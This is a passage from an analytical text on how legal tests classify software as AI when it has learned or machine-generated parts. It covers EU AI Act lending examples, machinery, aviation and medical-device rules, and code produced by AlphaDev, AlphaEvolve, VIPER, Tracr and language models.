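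A lending version of the weather example shows how unstable this boundary is. Suppose a bank's hand-written program simulates an applicant's finances under 10,000 possible paths for income and interest rates, and refuses the loan if the applicant runs out of money in more than 5% of them. The simulation takes a minute, so the bank trains a neural network to approximate its result in a fraction of a second. For one applicant, the simulation gives 4.9% and the network gives 5.1%. The network improves computational performance, as the cloud model does, but it also causes the bank to refuse a loan that the simulation would have approved.

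The bank could cite paragraph 43. A regulator could reply that the paragraph concerns physics, and that the network now makes a decision about a person. The regulator would probably win, but mainly because of what the system is used for, even though Article 3(1) is supposed to apply regardless of use.

A stricter test would be whether the output stays the same when the conventional method replaces the learned part. An inspector could check this without development records by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Branch predictors and learned indexes would pass, as would the inlining policy if the inspector compared what the compiled programs do. The cloud model, the satellite network and the bank's approximation would fail. More weather software would count as AI under this test, though few of these systems would be subject to any duties under the Act.

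The test would still miss differences in timing, and whether those matter depends on the setting. A delay in a car's emergency brake could cause a crash, but a similar delay at border control may matter little. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of two equally accurate face-recognition systems for border control, one faster than the other. Officials consider them the same system because passengers are queuing anyway, while the vendor calls the faster one a different product and charges more for it. Ferrario argues that the AI Act contains no test of its own for settling such a dispute.

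### A loan program with forty rules and one score

Most hybrid systems that affect people have no conventional fallback for their learned parts. Suppose a lender's program contains forty written rules, on matters such as age, residence and proof of income, and one score, an estimated risk of default produced by a set of decision trees trained on past loans. The program refuses anyone who fails a rule, then anyone whose estimated risk is above 8%. Out of 1,000 applicants, it refuses 300 under the rules and 70 of the remaining 700 because of the score.

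Under an any-part test, one learned component makes the whole program AI. The AI Act suggests this test, because recital 12 excludes only systems based on rules defined "solely" by people. The White House memo on federal agencies' use of AI has a similar exclusion. The test is easy to apply once an inspector has found a learned component. But it needs an exception for components that cannot change the output, because otherwise a learned database index would make a program AI.

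A material-influence test would cover the program only if the score has enough effect on the outcome. Colorado's 2026 act uses such a test, but applies it to the effect of the program's output on the lender's decision, not to the score's effect on the program. Applying the test inside the program would require choosing a measure of the score's effect. The score decides 7% of all applications (the figure a lender would cite), 10% of those that reach it, and 19% of refusals (the figure a rejected applicant would cite).

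The test also gives different results for different applicants. The score made no difference to the 300 who broke a rule, but it caused 70 others to be refused. The test suits a duty to explain an individual refusal, since the lender can look up what caused it, but is much less suited to a duty to test the program before release, when the lender doesn't yet know who will apply.

Finally, the most data-driven part could set the level for the whole program, as in the Fraunhofer researchers' five-level scale. Decision trees are at level 3a, so the program would have the capability to infer, however few people the score affects. If the lender replaced the trees with a regression on hand-made bins, it might well refuse the same 70 people, but the program would drop to level 1, where its status under the Act is unclear. An any-part test would still cover the program.

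The European Commission doesn't choose between these approaches. Its guidelines say only that classification should depend on a system's specific architecture and functionality. The any-part test, with the exception for parts that can't change the output, seems the best reading of recital 12, because a program with forty rules written by people and one learned rule still has a rule that people didn't write.

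### When the score only orders a queue or suggests a rule

Now suppose the lender stops using the score to refuse people. Staff assess all 700 remaining applications under a written policy, and the score only determines the order, with the safest applicants first. If the lender can fund every approved loan, the score affects only when each answer arrives, a little like a branch predictor. The delay can still be long: if staff handle 50 applications a day, the last applicant waits 14 working days. If the lender has money for only 500 loans that month, the order can also affect who gets one.

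A material-influence test would probably not cover the lender's queue while there was enough money, but would cover it once money ran short, even though nobody had changed the software. Article 6(3) of the AI Act contains a version of this test, which exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and predicting default from someone's personal data is profiling, so the lender would have difficulty using it even for a queue.

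In another version, the model never runs in the finished program. An analyst trains it on past loans and uses it to find that defaults rise sharply when debt payments take more than 38% of income. The analyst writes a forty-first rule that refuses anyone above 38%, then deletes the model. The new rule turns away 120 of the 700 applicants, so the pattern it revealed affects more people than the original score did.

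| Design | Any learned part | Material influence | Most data-driven part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score refuses above 8% | Covered | Probably covered | Level 3a, covered |
| Score orders the queue | Covered | Depends on whether money runs out | Level 3a, covered |
| Analyst copies a threshold into code | Not covered, if only the running program counts | Covered, if the threshold counts as learned | Probably level 2 at most, unclear |

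An inspector who looks only at the running program will find 41 written rules. The European Commission says that elements of the definition can be present while developers build a system and absent when people use it, which gives a regulator some basis for including the deleted model. The lender can answer that a person saw the evidence and chose the rule, as credit managers did long before machine learning. That answer is stronger if the analyst considered other thresholds and could have rejected the model's suggestion than if the analyst just copied the model's number, but the code is the same in both cases.

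### Dividing the model from the rest of the system

Sun and colleagues offer a way to divide a hybrid program into parts. In their review, they found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models. Most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, which in 2019 used "model" to mean a representation of a system's surroundings. By 2024, the OECD also used the word for the core component that turns inputs into outputs.

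Under a strict reading of the OECD's 2019 text, credit-scoring software was not an AI system by itself, because it had no "actuator" to carry out its decisions. In the OECD's diagram, people could fill that role, so the software and the bank's staff could form an AI system together. Sun and colleagues think this would surprise most of the public.

One definition of a model is its trained parameters plus its architecture. Under that definition, a chatbot's model includes the weights and any small add-on produced by further training, but not the company's standing instructions for the chatbot or any documents it looks up. Filters that block certain outputs are harder to classify, because some consist of written rules and others have their own trained parameters.

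They wrote this definition for neural networks, so the loan program fits it best if a network produces the score. The network's weights and structure are then the model. The forty rules, the application form and the 8% limit belong to the rest of the system, assuming a person chose the limit. If the analyst copies a threshold from the network and then deletes the network, the program no longer contains a model and is no longer an AI system under their definition.

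This division is clear, and an engineer could apply it to most programs in an afternoon. But it does not settle how much a learned part must matter for the whole program to count as an AI system. Sun and colleagues require an AI system to contain "one or more" models, so a single model is enough, and a phone with a perceptron in its processor could arguably qualify. They intended the definitions mainly to allocate duties between the company that trains a model and the company that builds a product around it.

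When a court decides whether developers are criminally liable for what a program produces, the written parts can matter more than the learned ones. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write sexual content. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at how the developers had changed the model's instructions and safety settings. The developers have appealed.

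A law that classified only the learned part would have missed those changes. It could also miss a fault in how the loan program's parts connect. If the network outputs a 3% risk as "3" but the written rule requires "0.03", the program will treat the risk as 300% and refuse the applicant. The network's prediction is correct and the rule works as written, so only a test of the whole program would find the error.

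## Rules for learned parts in machines, aircraft and medical devices

Manufacturers of industrial robots, aircraft and medical devices often have to show that a product is safe before they may sell it. They keep records of how they developed it, and for riskier products an outside examiner reads those records. An examiner with the training records for the spam filter SpamAssassin could tell whether people or a training algorithm chose its scores, which an inspector can't tell from the finished score file alone. Safety rules can also apply to just one learned part of a product, so nobody has to classify a whole hybrid program as learned or conventional.

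### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines against its safety requirements. For six categories, they must use a notified body, an outside organization that a member state has approved to examine products. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, four of the six are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The fifth consists of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The sixth consists of machines with a built-in system of this kind, but the requirement applies only to that system, according to *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA.

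Suppose a camera films the floor around a robot arm, and software stops the arm when a person comes near. The software is outside these categories if it follows a programmer's rule that compares each image with a picture of the empty floor, but inside them if it is a neural network that keeps training on images from the factory. The European Union explains in the regulation's recitals that such systems depend on data and can be opaque, which might make harm considerably more likely and more severe.

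### Does a frozen model evolve?

Many manufacturers would train the network in advance, fix its parameters, test it and sell it. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and people disagree about whether the term covers such a model.

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving behaviour" suggests that the term does not cover a frozen network, which behaves the same way on its last day as on its first. IBF Solutions, a product-safety consultancy, quotes a passage from the regulation's annexes on hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and this wording describes change after sale. *Control systems in the new regulation*, published in the French technical reference work *Techniques de l'ingénieur*, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term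 would add nothing to "machine learning".

However, the reasons for the category, a network's opacity and its dependence on training data, still apply after the developer fixes its parameters. TÜV AI.Lab (2026) lists properties specific to AI, and only a few of them, such as the ability to learn and behaviour that changes in use, require a model that continues to adapt. Most, including limited predictability and poor explainability, also apply to frozen models.

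Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that people programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition, but it is unclear whether it meets the second, because nobody programmed it in the usual sense. Gorenflos López puts the exempt software at one extreme and software that keeps learning at the other, with many possible gradations between them.

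Organizations that examine machines have adopted the broad reading. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* acknowledges that there is no official definition and offers a working one that covers machine learning software whether it is trained before or during use. The testing company Intertek (2025) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that a frozen model's ability to respond to new patterns is a form of evolved behaviour. That argument is too broad, because it also applies to the hand-written camera rule, which responds to images it has never seen. Both organizations sell the services that the broad reading would make necessary.

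Although the narrow reading fits the wording better, EU judges often give a lot of weight to purpose, which the broad reading fits better. A manufacturer would therefore be unwise to rely on the narrow reading. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, which it aimed to finish by January 2027. But it told national experts that the guide would not give binding interpretations, according to its minutes, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

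For a camera sold separately, the dispute may make little difference at first. Devices that detect people are on another list in the regulation, and their manufacturers can avoid assessment by a notified body only if official technical standards cover all the relevant safety requirements. At the same meeting, the European Commission confirmed that a delay in the standards would not exempt anyone from outside assessment. A representative of the standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and said that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems.

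The dispute matters more when a robot maker builds the frozen network into its own robot, because the list of separately sold devices may not apply. On the narrow reading, the maker could then self-certify the robot.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act applies to machines, but it did not define self-evolving behaviour. Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system used in a product is high-risk if it is a "safety component" and product law requires an outside assessment. A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it fails. In its May 2026 draft guidance, the European Commission treated these as separate tests, one of purpose and one of consequences:

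| AI system | Is safety its purpose? | Could its failure cause injury? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a robot near a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that times a lift's doors | No, efficiency | Yes | Yes |
| Software that tunes a gas appliance's flame | No, saving energy | Yes, if a fault could cause fire or carbon monoxide | Yes |
| Software that schedules the heating | No, saving energy | No, only discomfort or higher bills | No |

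The purpose test relies on what the manufacturer writes in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. The consequences test is harder for the manufacturer to influence, because it relies on the product's design and an analysis of how it can fail.

The amendment wrote much of this guidance into law. It defines a safety function as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, it also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as assisting users, optimizing performance or adding convenience. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents this as a narrower definition, but the next paragraph of the Act brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the lift-door and gas-flame examples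 still qualify.

The difference may lie in damage to property, which the definition mentions but the paragraph limiting the exclusion does not. Software that optimizes an unattended furnace, and could at worst wreck it, might therefore have been a safety component before July but not since.

None of this separates learned models from conventional software, because it concerns what the software does. A hand-written program that closes lift doors on people is just as dangerous as a learned one, but only an AI system can be classed as a high-risk AI system. Whether the software was learned or written by hand therefore still has to be settled first.

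The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Industry had lobbied for such a change. PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* quotes VDMA's deputy director, Hartmut Rauen, warning of "burdensome double regulation".

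The change makes the dispute over frozen models more important. Adaptiveness is optional in the Act's definition of an AI system, so the robot camera counts as AI even though its model is frozen. But the new requirements will cover only high-risk systems, and a built-in camera is high-risk only if machinery law requires an outside assessment. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", the robot maker could avoid both the outside assessment and the new requirements.

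### Why aircraft software rules do not fit trained weights

Aircraft makers usually show that their software is safe by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The more harm a failure could do, the more objectives the developers must meet, up to 71 for software that could cause a crash. They link each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, and those to the lines of code that implement them. A reviewer can follow the links in both directions and find code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

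For example, a requirement might be to sound a horn if the pilot applies take-off power while the flaps are in the wrong position. A programmer can write that as a single if-statement with two conditions. At the highest level, tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three cases: high power with the flaps wrong, high power with the flaps right, and low power with the flaps wrong.

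Suppose a neural network finds the runway in camera images. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. A short piece of code does this for every neuron, and developers can trace that code to a requirement to run the network correctly. But if the network has a million weights, they can't trace the value of an individual weight, such as 0.37, to any requirement.

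Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either. The code's main decision is whether a total is negative, and one image normally produces both positive and negative totals, so it exercises both branches. It would still do so if someone replaced all million weights with random numbers. Other tests would quickly show that the network could no longer find a runway, but even many successful tests provide little evidence of how a well-trained network treats images that fall between the tested ones.

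DO-178C allows developers to keep values in a separate data file and check the file against requirements. They could put a learned model's weights there, but the only requirement they could check them against would be to use the values that training produced.

### A boundary around the learned part

Regulators and industry propose to draw a boundary around the learned part and ask for different evidence for what is inside it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took this approach in guidance papers and then in a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Committees of EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE International have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, with a similar approach. The standard's basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", a defined group of software or hardware items that includes at least one trained model. For the runway detector,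 the constituent might contain the network and the code that resizes each image.

Outside the boundary, DO-178C still applies. Inside it, the developers' work runs roughly as follows:

1. They define the conditions in which the part must work, such as daylight approaches with at least five kilometres of visibility.
2. They set requirements for the data and show that the images cover those conditions.
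3. They keep the images for training, tuning and final testing apart.
4. They record how they trained the model and check its performance on the test images.
5. They describe the finished model exactly, so that engineers can build it into the aircraft and confirm that it still behaves as it did in testing.

Developers can't trace a requirement to a weight, so they provide evidence about data and training instead. This evidence is weaker because it shows that the model works on a good sample of images, but not why it works. However, it exists only if somebody trained a model, so a developer who has to produce it can hardly mistake the runway detector for conventional software.

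Aviation has mostly avoided the dispute over frozen models by using clearer terms. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training has ended, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. The drafts of the joint standard focus on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, the kind whose status is unclear under the Machinery Regulation.

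At the end of 2025, the joint standard was still a draft and EASA's proposal was open for comment until February 2026. EASA also planned another proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The Commission already had to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when adopting rules on AI safety components under some parts of aviation law, and the July 2026 amendment extended this duty to more parts.

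The boundary works less well when an optimizer produces something that does not look like machine learning. ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, looks up its advice in large tables of numbers, which an optimization program calculated from a model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties for collisions and false alarms. RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for the airliner version in 2018, when they had no machine learning standard to draw on.

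By then, Stanford researchers had already trained neural networks to imitate the tables in a version for drones, reducing about two gigabytes of data to less than three megabytes. The networks would clearly be machine learning constituents, but the tables probably would not be. An optimizer chose the numbers in both, so both are learned by a strict origin test. Aviation engineers have a practical reason to treat them differently, since they can look up the advice for any listed situation in the table, but that reason concerns transparency rather than origin.

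### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before companies may sell them. It calls device software an "AI-enabled device software function" if the software relies on one or more AI models to achieve its purpose. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that companies say in their applications that a device uses AI, and describe the model, the data used to develop it and how they tested it. The category depends on what is inside the device, so it includes frozen models as well as models that keep learning.

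The FDA handles adaptation separately, under its rules for device changes. A company normally needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily be such a change. In December 2022, Congress allowed companies to get certain changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks that such plans for AI devices include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

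Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans, and wants to retrain it for a new type of scanner. Its plan might require at least 92% sensitivity (the share of real strokes it finds) and 88% specificity (the share of healthy scans it clears) on 2,000 new scans. If the retrained model reaches 93% and 89%, the company can release it without another review, but if sensitivity is only 91%, the plan does not permit the release. The plan also would not let the company add tumour detection, because that would be a new use.

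Congress did not limit change plans to AI, so a company can also propose one for a conventional device. If software is wrongly classified as learned or conventional, the company can still use a plan, but the mistake may lead to the wrong tests.

The European Union's AI Act defines AI to include both written knowledge and learned models, but the EU separates the two when it decides who may examine them. Medical devices stayed in the part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly, and the July amendment added a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers expert systems, other symbolic AI, and search and optimization. Separate codes cover machine learning on structured data, signals, text and images. Choosing the wrong code could send a device to an examiner with the wrong expertise, which is less serious than no examination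 at all.

### The FDA's public list

The FDA also publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized. The list passed 1,200 entries in 2025. The agency identifies the devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its authorizations and by checking how it classified them. It warns that the list is not comprehensive.

Searching the summaries is a much weaker method than the review itself. Companies often write the summaries, so a search should find a stroke detector whose summary mentions "deep learning" but may miss one whose summary mentions only a "proprietary algorithm". The full application could show whether the device uses a learned model, but it is mostly confidential. Counts of AI devices based on the list therefore partly reflect how companies describe their products.

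The list also leaves out software that never needed authorization. Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors is not a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The same conditions apply to hand-written and learned software, although a doctor will usually find a written rule easier to review. The law does not exempt software that analyses medical images, so the stroke detector needs authorization. A hospital program that recommends a treatment from a patient's records might not.

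### Who sees the records, and when

The table compares four kinds of safety software under the three sets of rules. The machinery entries apply to software built into the machine.

| How the software got its behaviour | EU machinery | Aviation drafts | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote the rules | Outside the category | DO-178C | Ordinary device software |
| An optimizer filled in a table | Unclear | Probably DO-178C | Unclear |
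| Trained, then frozen | Disputed | Machine learning constituent | AI-enabled |
| Still learning in use | Notified body | Not yet covered | AI-enabled, with a change plan or new reviews |

The rules for aviation and medical devices are clearer on frozen models than the rules for machinery, partly because regulators can examine the software before deciding what kind it is. An aviation authority oversees the approval of flight-critical software whether or not it contains a learned model, and the FDA reviews a stroke detector whatever method it uses. Reviewers can therefore ask for the development records, which gives them a chance to correct the label if the company has used the wrong one.

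Under the machinery rules, a robot maker first decides whether the robot's built-in camera has self-evolving behaviour, and a notified body sees the training records only if the maker decides that it does. A maker that reads that term narrowly avoids paying for an examination, and its decision may go unchecked by outsiders until an official asks for the file, perhaps after an accident.

Machinery also lacks a single expert regulator. Manufacturers can choose among notified bodies, which could adopt different working definitions until a court or the Commission's guide aligns them. The bodies had set up a working group on AI safety features by April 2025, which may help, but any agreement they reach can only affect the machines that manufacturers bring to them.

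The European Union's machinery law still defines source code in terms that suit conventional software, as code written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". An official who asked for the robot camera's source code would get the short program that multiplies and adds, and would have to ask separately for the weights and the training data.

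## Code found by search or written by a language model

Optimization can produce ordinary source code as well as weights, and language models can write such code too. An official who asks for source code may therefore receive a short, readable program that no person devised. A legal test that depends on who devised a program's rules has to classify programs that look entirely conventional.

### Sorting routines found by playing a game

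AlphaDev is a Google DeepMind program that searches for faster ways to sort very short lists of numbers. Software that sorts a long list calls these short routines over and over, so saving one instruction is worthwhile. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how they turned the search into a single-player game:

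1. The game starts with an empty program in assembly, the basic instructions of a processor.
2. A neural network takes the program so far and the state of the processor's memory, and estimates which instructions are worth adding.
3. A search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations, then adds one instruction.
4. The game runs the program on test lists and gives a reward for correct sorting and for a short or fast program.
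5. Training adjusts the network using the games played, so that later searches begin with better estimates.

AlphaDev found a routine for sorting three numbers that uses 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human design. The researchers checked by brute force that no shorter routine exists. For four numbers, AlphaDev matched the human figure of 28, and for five it needed 42 instead of 46.

One of the instructions removed was in a step where the usual routine calculates the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step has already made sure that B is no greater than C, so the routine only needs to find the smaller of A and B.

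People then worked out what the assembly code did and rewrote it in C++. After a review, the routines for three, four and five numbers entered LLVM's standard C++ library, which millions of developers use. Sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. The search accounts for only part of this gain, because some of it came from avoiding branches, as the best human designs also do. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that a routine for hashing (turning data into short codes for quick lookup) entered another public library the same year.

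### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose the code. A programmer supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that tests and scores each new version, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. The language models suggest changes, and the best correct programs go into a database that the next round starts from.

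Google used an early version on Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processor capacity is still free, and that capacity is then wasted. Borg gives each suitable machine a score and favours the highest. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, the search started from the rule already in use and arrived at this one:

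score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, m is only 0.1 and the score falls to −5.8. Borg ranks the first machine higher because the job would take equal shares of its free processors and memory. Putting the job on the second machine would leave 72 gigabytes of memory free with only 2 processors to use it.

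Google scored candidate rules in a simulator on past workloads, then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. The new rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and it had been running for more than a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported it. Google also considered training a neural network for the task by reinforcement learning, but chose the formula because it performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

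A more recent example comes from Spanner, a Google database that periodically merges its stored files and rewrites data each time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the AlphaEvolve system refined the rules for these merges and cut the data written per request by 20%. Outside companies can now use the system too. InfoQ's *AlphaEvolve generally available* (2026) notes that it works only where software can score the results automatically. That condition excludes a lot of programming, but not hiring or lending rules, which an employer or bank could score against past cases.

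### A tree from a network, and a network from a program

Some methods turn a neural network into readable rules. One of them, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate a network that plays a game or controls a machine (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*). VIPER first runs the network and records each situation and the network's action. It fits a tree to these records and runs the tree. It then records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, adds these records to the data and fits another tree. After many rounds (80 for the video game Pong), it keeps the best tree.

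VIPER gives more weight to situations where a bad move would lose more points. If the best move is worth 20 points and the worst is worth 5, the weight is 15, but if the worst is worth 19, the weight is 1. This keeps its decision trees small, because they don't need branches for choices that hardly matter.

For cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, a decision tree with one question and two possible answers, equivalent to a single if-statement in code, earned a perfect score. The tree for a simplified version of Pong had 31 nodes (questions and answers). Verification software found a starting position from which that tree could lose, so the researchers added a node by hand and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

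Readable rules can still be hard to understand. The VIPER tree for the original Pong had 769 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone can trace the rules behind a given move in a VIPER tree, but a person can't work through a deep tree unaided.

Tracr, by contrast, converts a program that a person wrote into the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built it to test tools for explaining networks, since researchers can compare a tool's explanation with the original program.

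One of their programs sorts a list of different numbers by counting how many others are smaller than each one. For 30, 10 and 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are also the numbers' positions in the sorted list, counting from zero. Tracr converts the program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It works out which values each operation can produce.
3. It translates each operation into a small block of network.
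4. It assigns the blocks to layers.
5. It joins them into one model.
6. It writes out the weights.

The transformer then sorts lists, although nobody trained it and it has never processed an example.

### How three legal tests classify them

Recital 12 of the EU AI Act excludes rules defined "solely by natural persons", and the US federal memo has a similar exclusion. New York City's hiring rule instead depends on whether a computer helped choose the inputs and weights to make a prediction more accurate.

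The European exclusion, read literally, does not cover AlphaDev's routines. People wrote and approved the C++, but the search chose the sequence of operations. The European Commission excludes ordinary database software only if no learning took place at any stage of its life. A database that calls AlphaDev's routine seems to fail that condition, even though it returns the same records in the same order. Many other C++ programs would fail it too. The exception for learned parts that cannot change a program's output would solve this, since the routine affects only speed.

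Google's scheduling rule is a stronger candidate for coverage. The rule determines where jobs run, and an optimizer chose it for its results on past data, much as training chooses weights. Google could reply that people supplied the starting rule and the measure of success, as Google Cloud asks its customers to do. But anyone who trains a neural network also picks a measure of success, and nobody says they defined the network's rules.

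New York's rule would not cover the scheduling formula even if it chose among job applicants instead of machines, because the search that found it aimed to reduce waste, not to predict anything accurately. The rule would apply if an employer gave AlphaEvolve a recruiter's checklist and scored each new version by how well it predicted the success of 600 past hires, because a computer would then have identified the factors and their weights in order to improve accuracy. The rule would probably also cover a VIPER-style tree that imitated a hiring network. The employer might argue that the tree was fitted to copy the network and not to be accurate, but the tree copies the network's predictions about applicants.

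Both exclusions apply to Tracr's sorting transformer because people wrote every rule, even though its file suggests a learned model. The transformer does not meet the New York rule's condition about accuracy, because a computer calculated its parameters only to reproduce the program.

Compressing a compiled model can remove that status. Lindner and colleagues compressed theirs by training one additional set of weights to fit the same computation into less space. An optimizer then chose some of the numbers, so people no longer "solely" defined everything, although the model is supposed to do exactly what it did before.

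| System | EU exclusion for human rules | New York's rule, if an employer used it for hiring | US federal exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev's sorting routine | Does not apply, read literally | Not covered, since it predicts nothing | Does not apply, read literally |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | Does not apply | Covered only if the search aimed at accuracy | Does not apply |
| VIPER's decision tree | Does not apply | Probably covered | Does not apply |
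| Tracr's transformer, before compression | Applies | Not covered | Applies |

A system that no exclusion covers must still meet the definition of AI. The AI Act requires it to infer how to generate its outputs, and the US statute requires it to fit one of five descriptions. A sorting routine probably does neither. The scheduling rule probably qualifies in the EU, because the Commission lists search and optimization among AI techniques and counts what happens during development. It would carry no high-risk duties, since assigning jobs to machines is not a listed use.

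### When a language model writes the program

Far more programs come from language models than from AlphaEvolve. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%, and it has grown since. These figures measure how much of the code AI produced, not who decided what the programs should do.

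The programs at issue here run without the language model once it has written them.

The argument that the EU exclusion no longer covers such programs appeared in print before the AI Act was final. In *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I*, Barczentewicz and Stout (2024) noted that programmers already used tools such as GitHub Copilot to generate code, so some people might argue that the rules in such code are not "defined solely by natural persons". They raised this reading as a risk of the wording without favouring it, and their wider complaint was that the Act might cover nearly all software.

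The text gives the argument some support because "solely" is a strict word, and it is hard to say that people alone wrote a program if a model wrote half of it. The Commission's guidelines, which do not mention code written by AI, add to the difficulty by describing basic data processing as based on "fixed human-programmed rules".

One reply is that a person who reviews and adopts code has defined its rules, since the recital's wording requires people to define the rules but not to type them. Similarly, a manager who signs a policy that an assistant drafted is still responsible for setting it. The engineers who accepted the code in Pichai's figures would then count as having defined its rules.

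Treating code as conventional once a person has reviewed and adopted it works well when the reviewer understands the code and could have changed it, but poorly when someone approves 2,000 lines in ten minutes. If adoption were enough, any learned model simple enough to read could also become conventional software once someone approved it. A credit manager can review and adopt a fitted scorecard, for example, and Google's engineers reviewed the evolved scheduling rule.

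A narrower version of the reply depends on who chose the rule. Suppose a recruiter gives a language model the sales checklist from the New York example, including the points, and asks for a program. The recruiter has defined the rule, and the model has done roughly what a compiler does. Compilers have generated the processor instructions in ordinary software for decades, and nobody concludes from this that the software's rules weren't defined by humans. If the recruiter asks only for "a program to score sales applicants" and the model produces the same points, the comparison fails because the model has set how much experience counts, which a compiler doesn't do.

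The other reply is that the finished program infers nothing. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) supports this reply, although it addresses a different question. It argues that the definition depends on whether a system infers *how* to produce its outputs. An ordinary compiler, however complex, is therefore not AI, because it follows a method it already has. On this reading, a payroll program is not AI either, even if a language model wrote it. The language model is the AI system, and the program is one of its outputs, like an essay.

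Taken alone, this reply would also exempt Graham's word table, which is why the Commission counts the building phase. But training calculated the word probabilities from mail, whereas the language model wrote the payroll program from a description, and nobody fitted the program to payroll data. Recital 12 refers to deriving models or algorithms "from inputs or data". A regulator could answer that a written request is also an input, so the wording doesn't settle whether the two cases should be treated differently.

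Hermanns and colleagues classify a system that decides asylum claims by a method learned from data as AI, but not one that applies human-defined rules. Suppose an official asks a language model to write both the criteria and the code, then installs the result. The program applies fixed rules, like the second system, but no human defined them. On a strict reading of the Act's definition, the program is probably not an AI system, because it infers nothing and no one fitted it to data. The claimant would then lose the Act's protection, even though perhaps nobody has thought about the criteria.

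The recruiter's checklist shows how much the classification of code depends on how it was produced. Each method in the table below can produce the same few lines of code, which assign 3, 4 and 1 points.

| Who chose the points | EU exclusion for human rules | New York's rule | US federal exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter, who also wrote the code | Applies | Not covered | Applies |
| The recruiter, but a language model wrote the code | Probably applies | Not covered | Probably applies |
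| A language model, from a one-line request | Doubtful | Unclear | Doubtful |
| A regression on 600 past hires | Does not apply | Covered | Does not apply |

It is unclear how New York's rule applies to the third row, because a computer identified the inputs and their importance but did not test them against anything. An employer could argue that the model only produced plausible numbers, while an applicant could respond that the purpose of the request was to get a good prediction.

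### Two histories, one program

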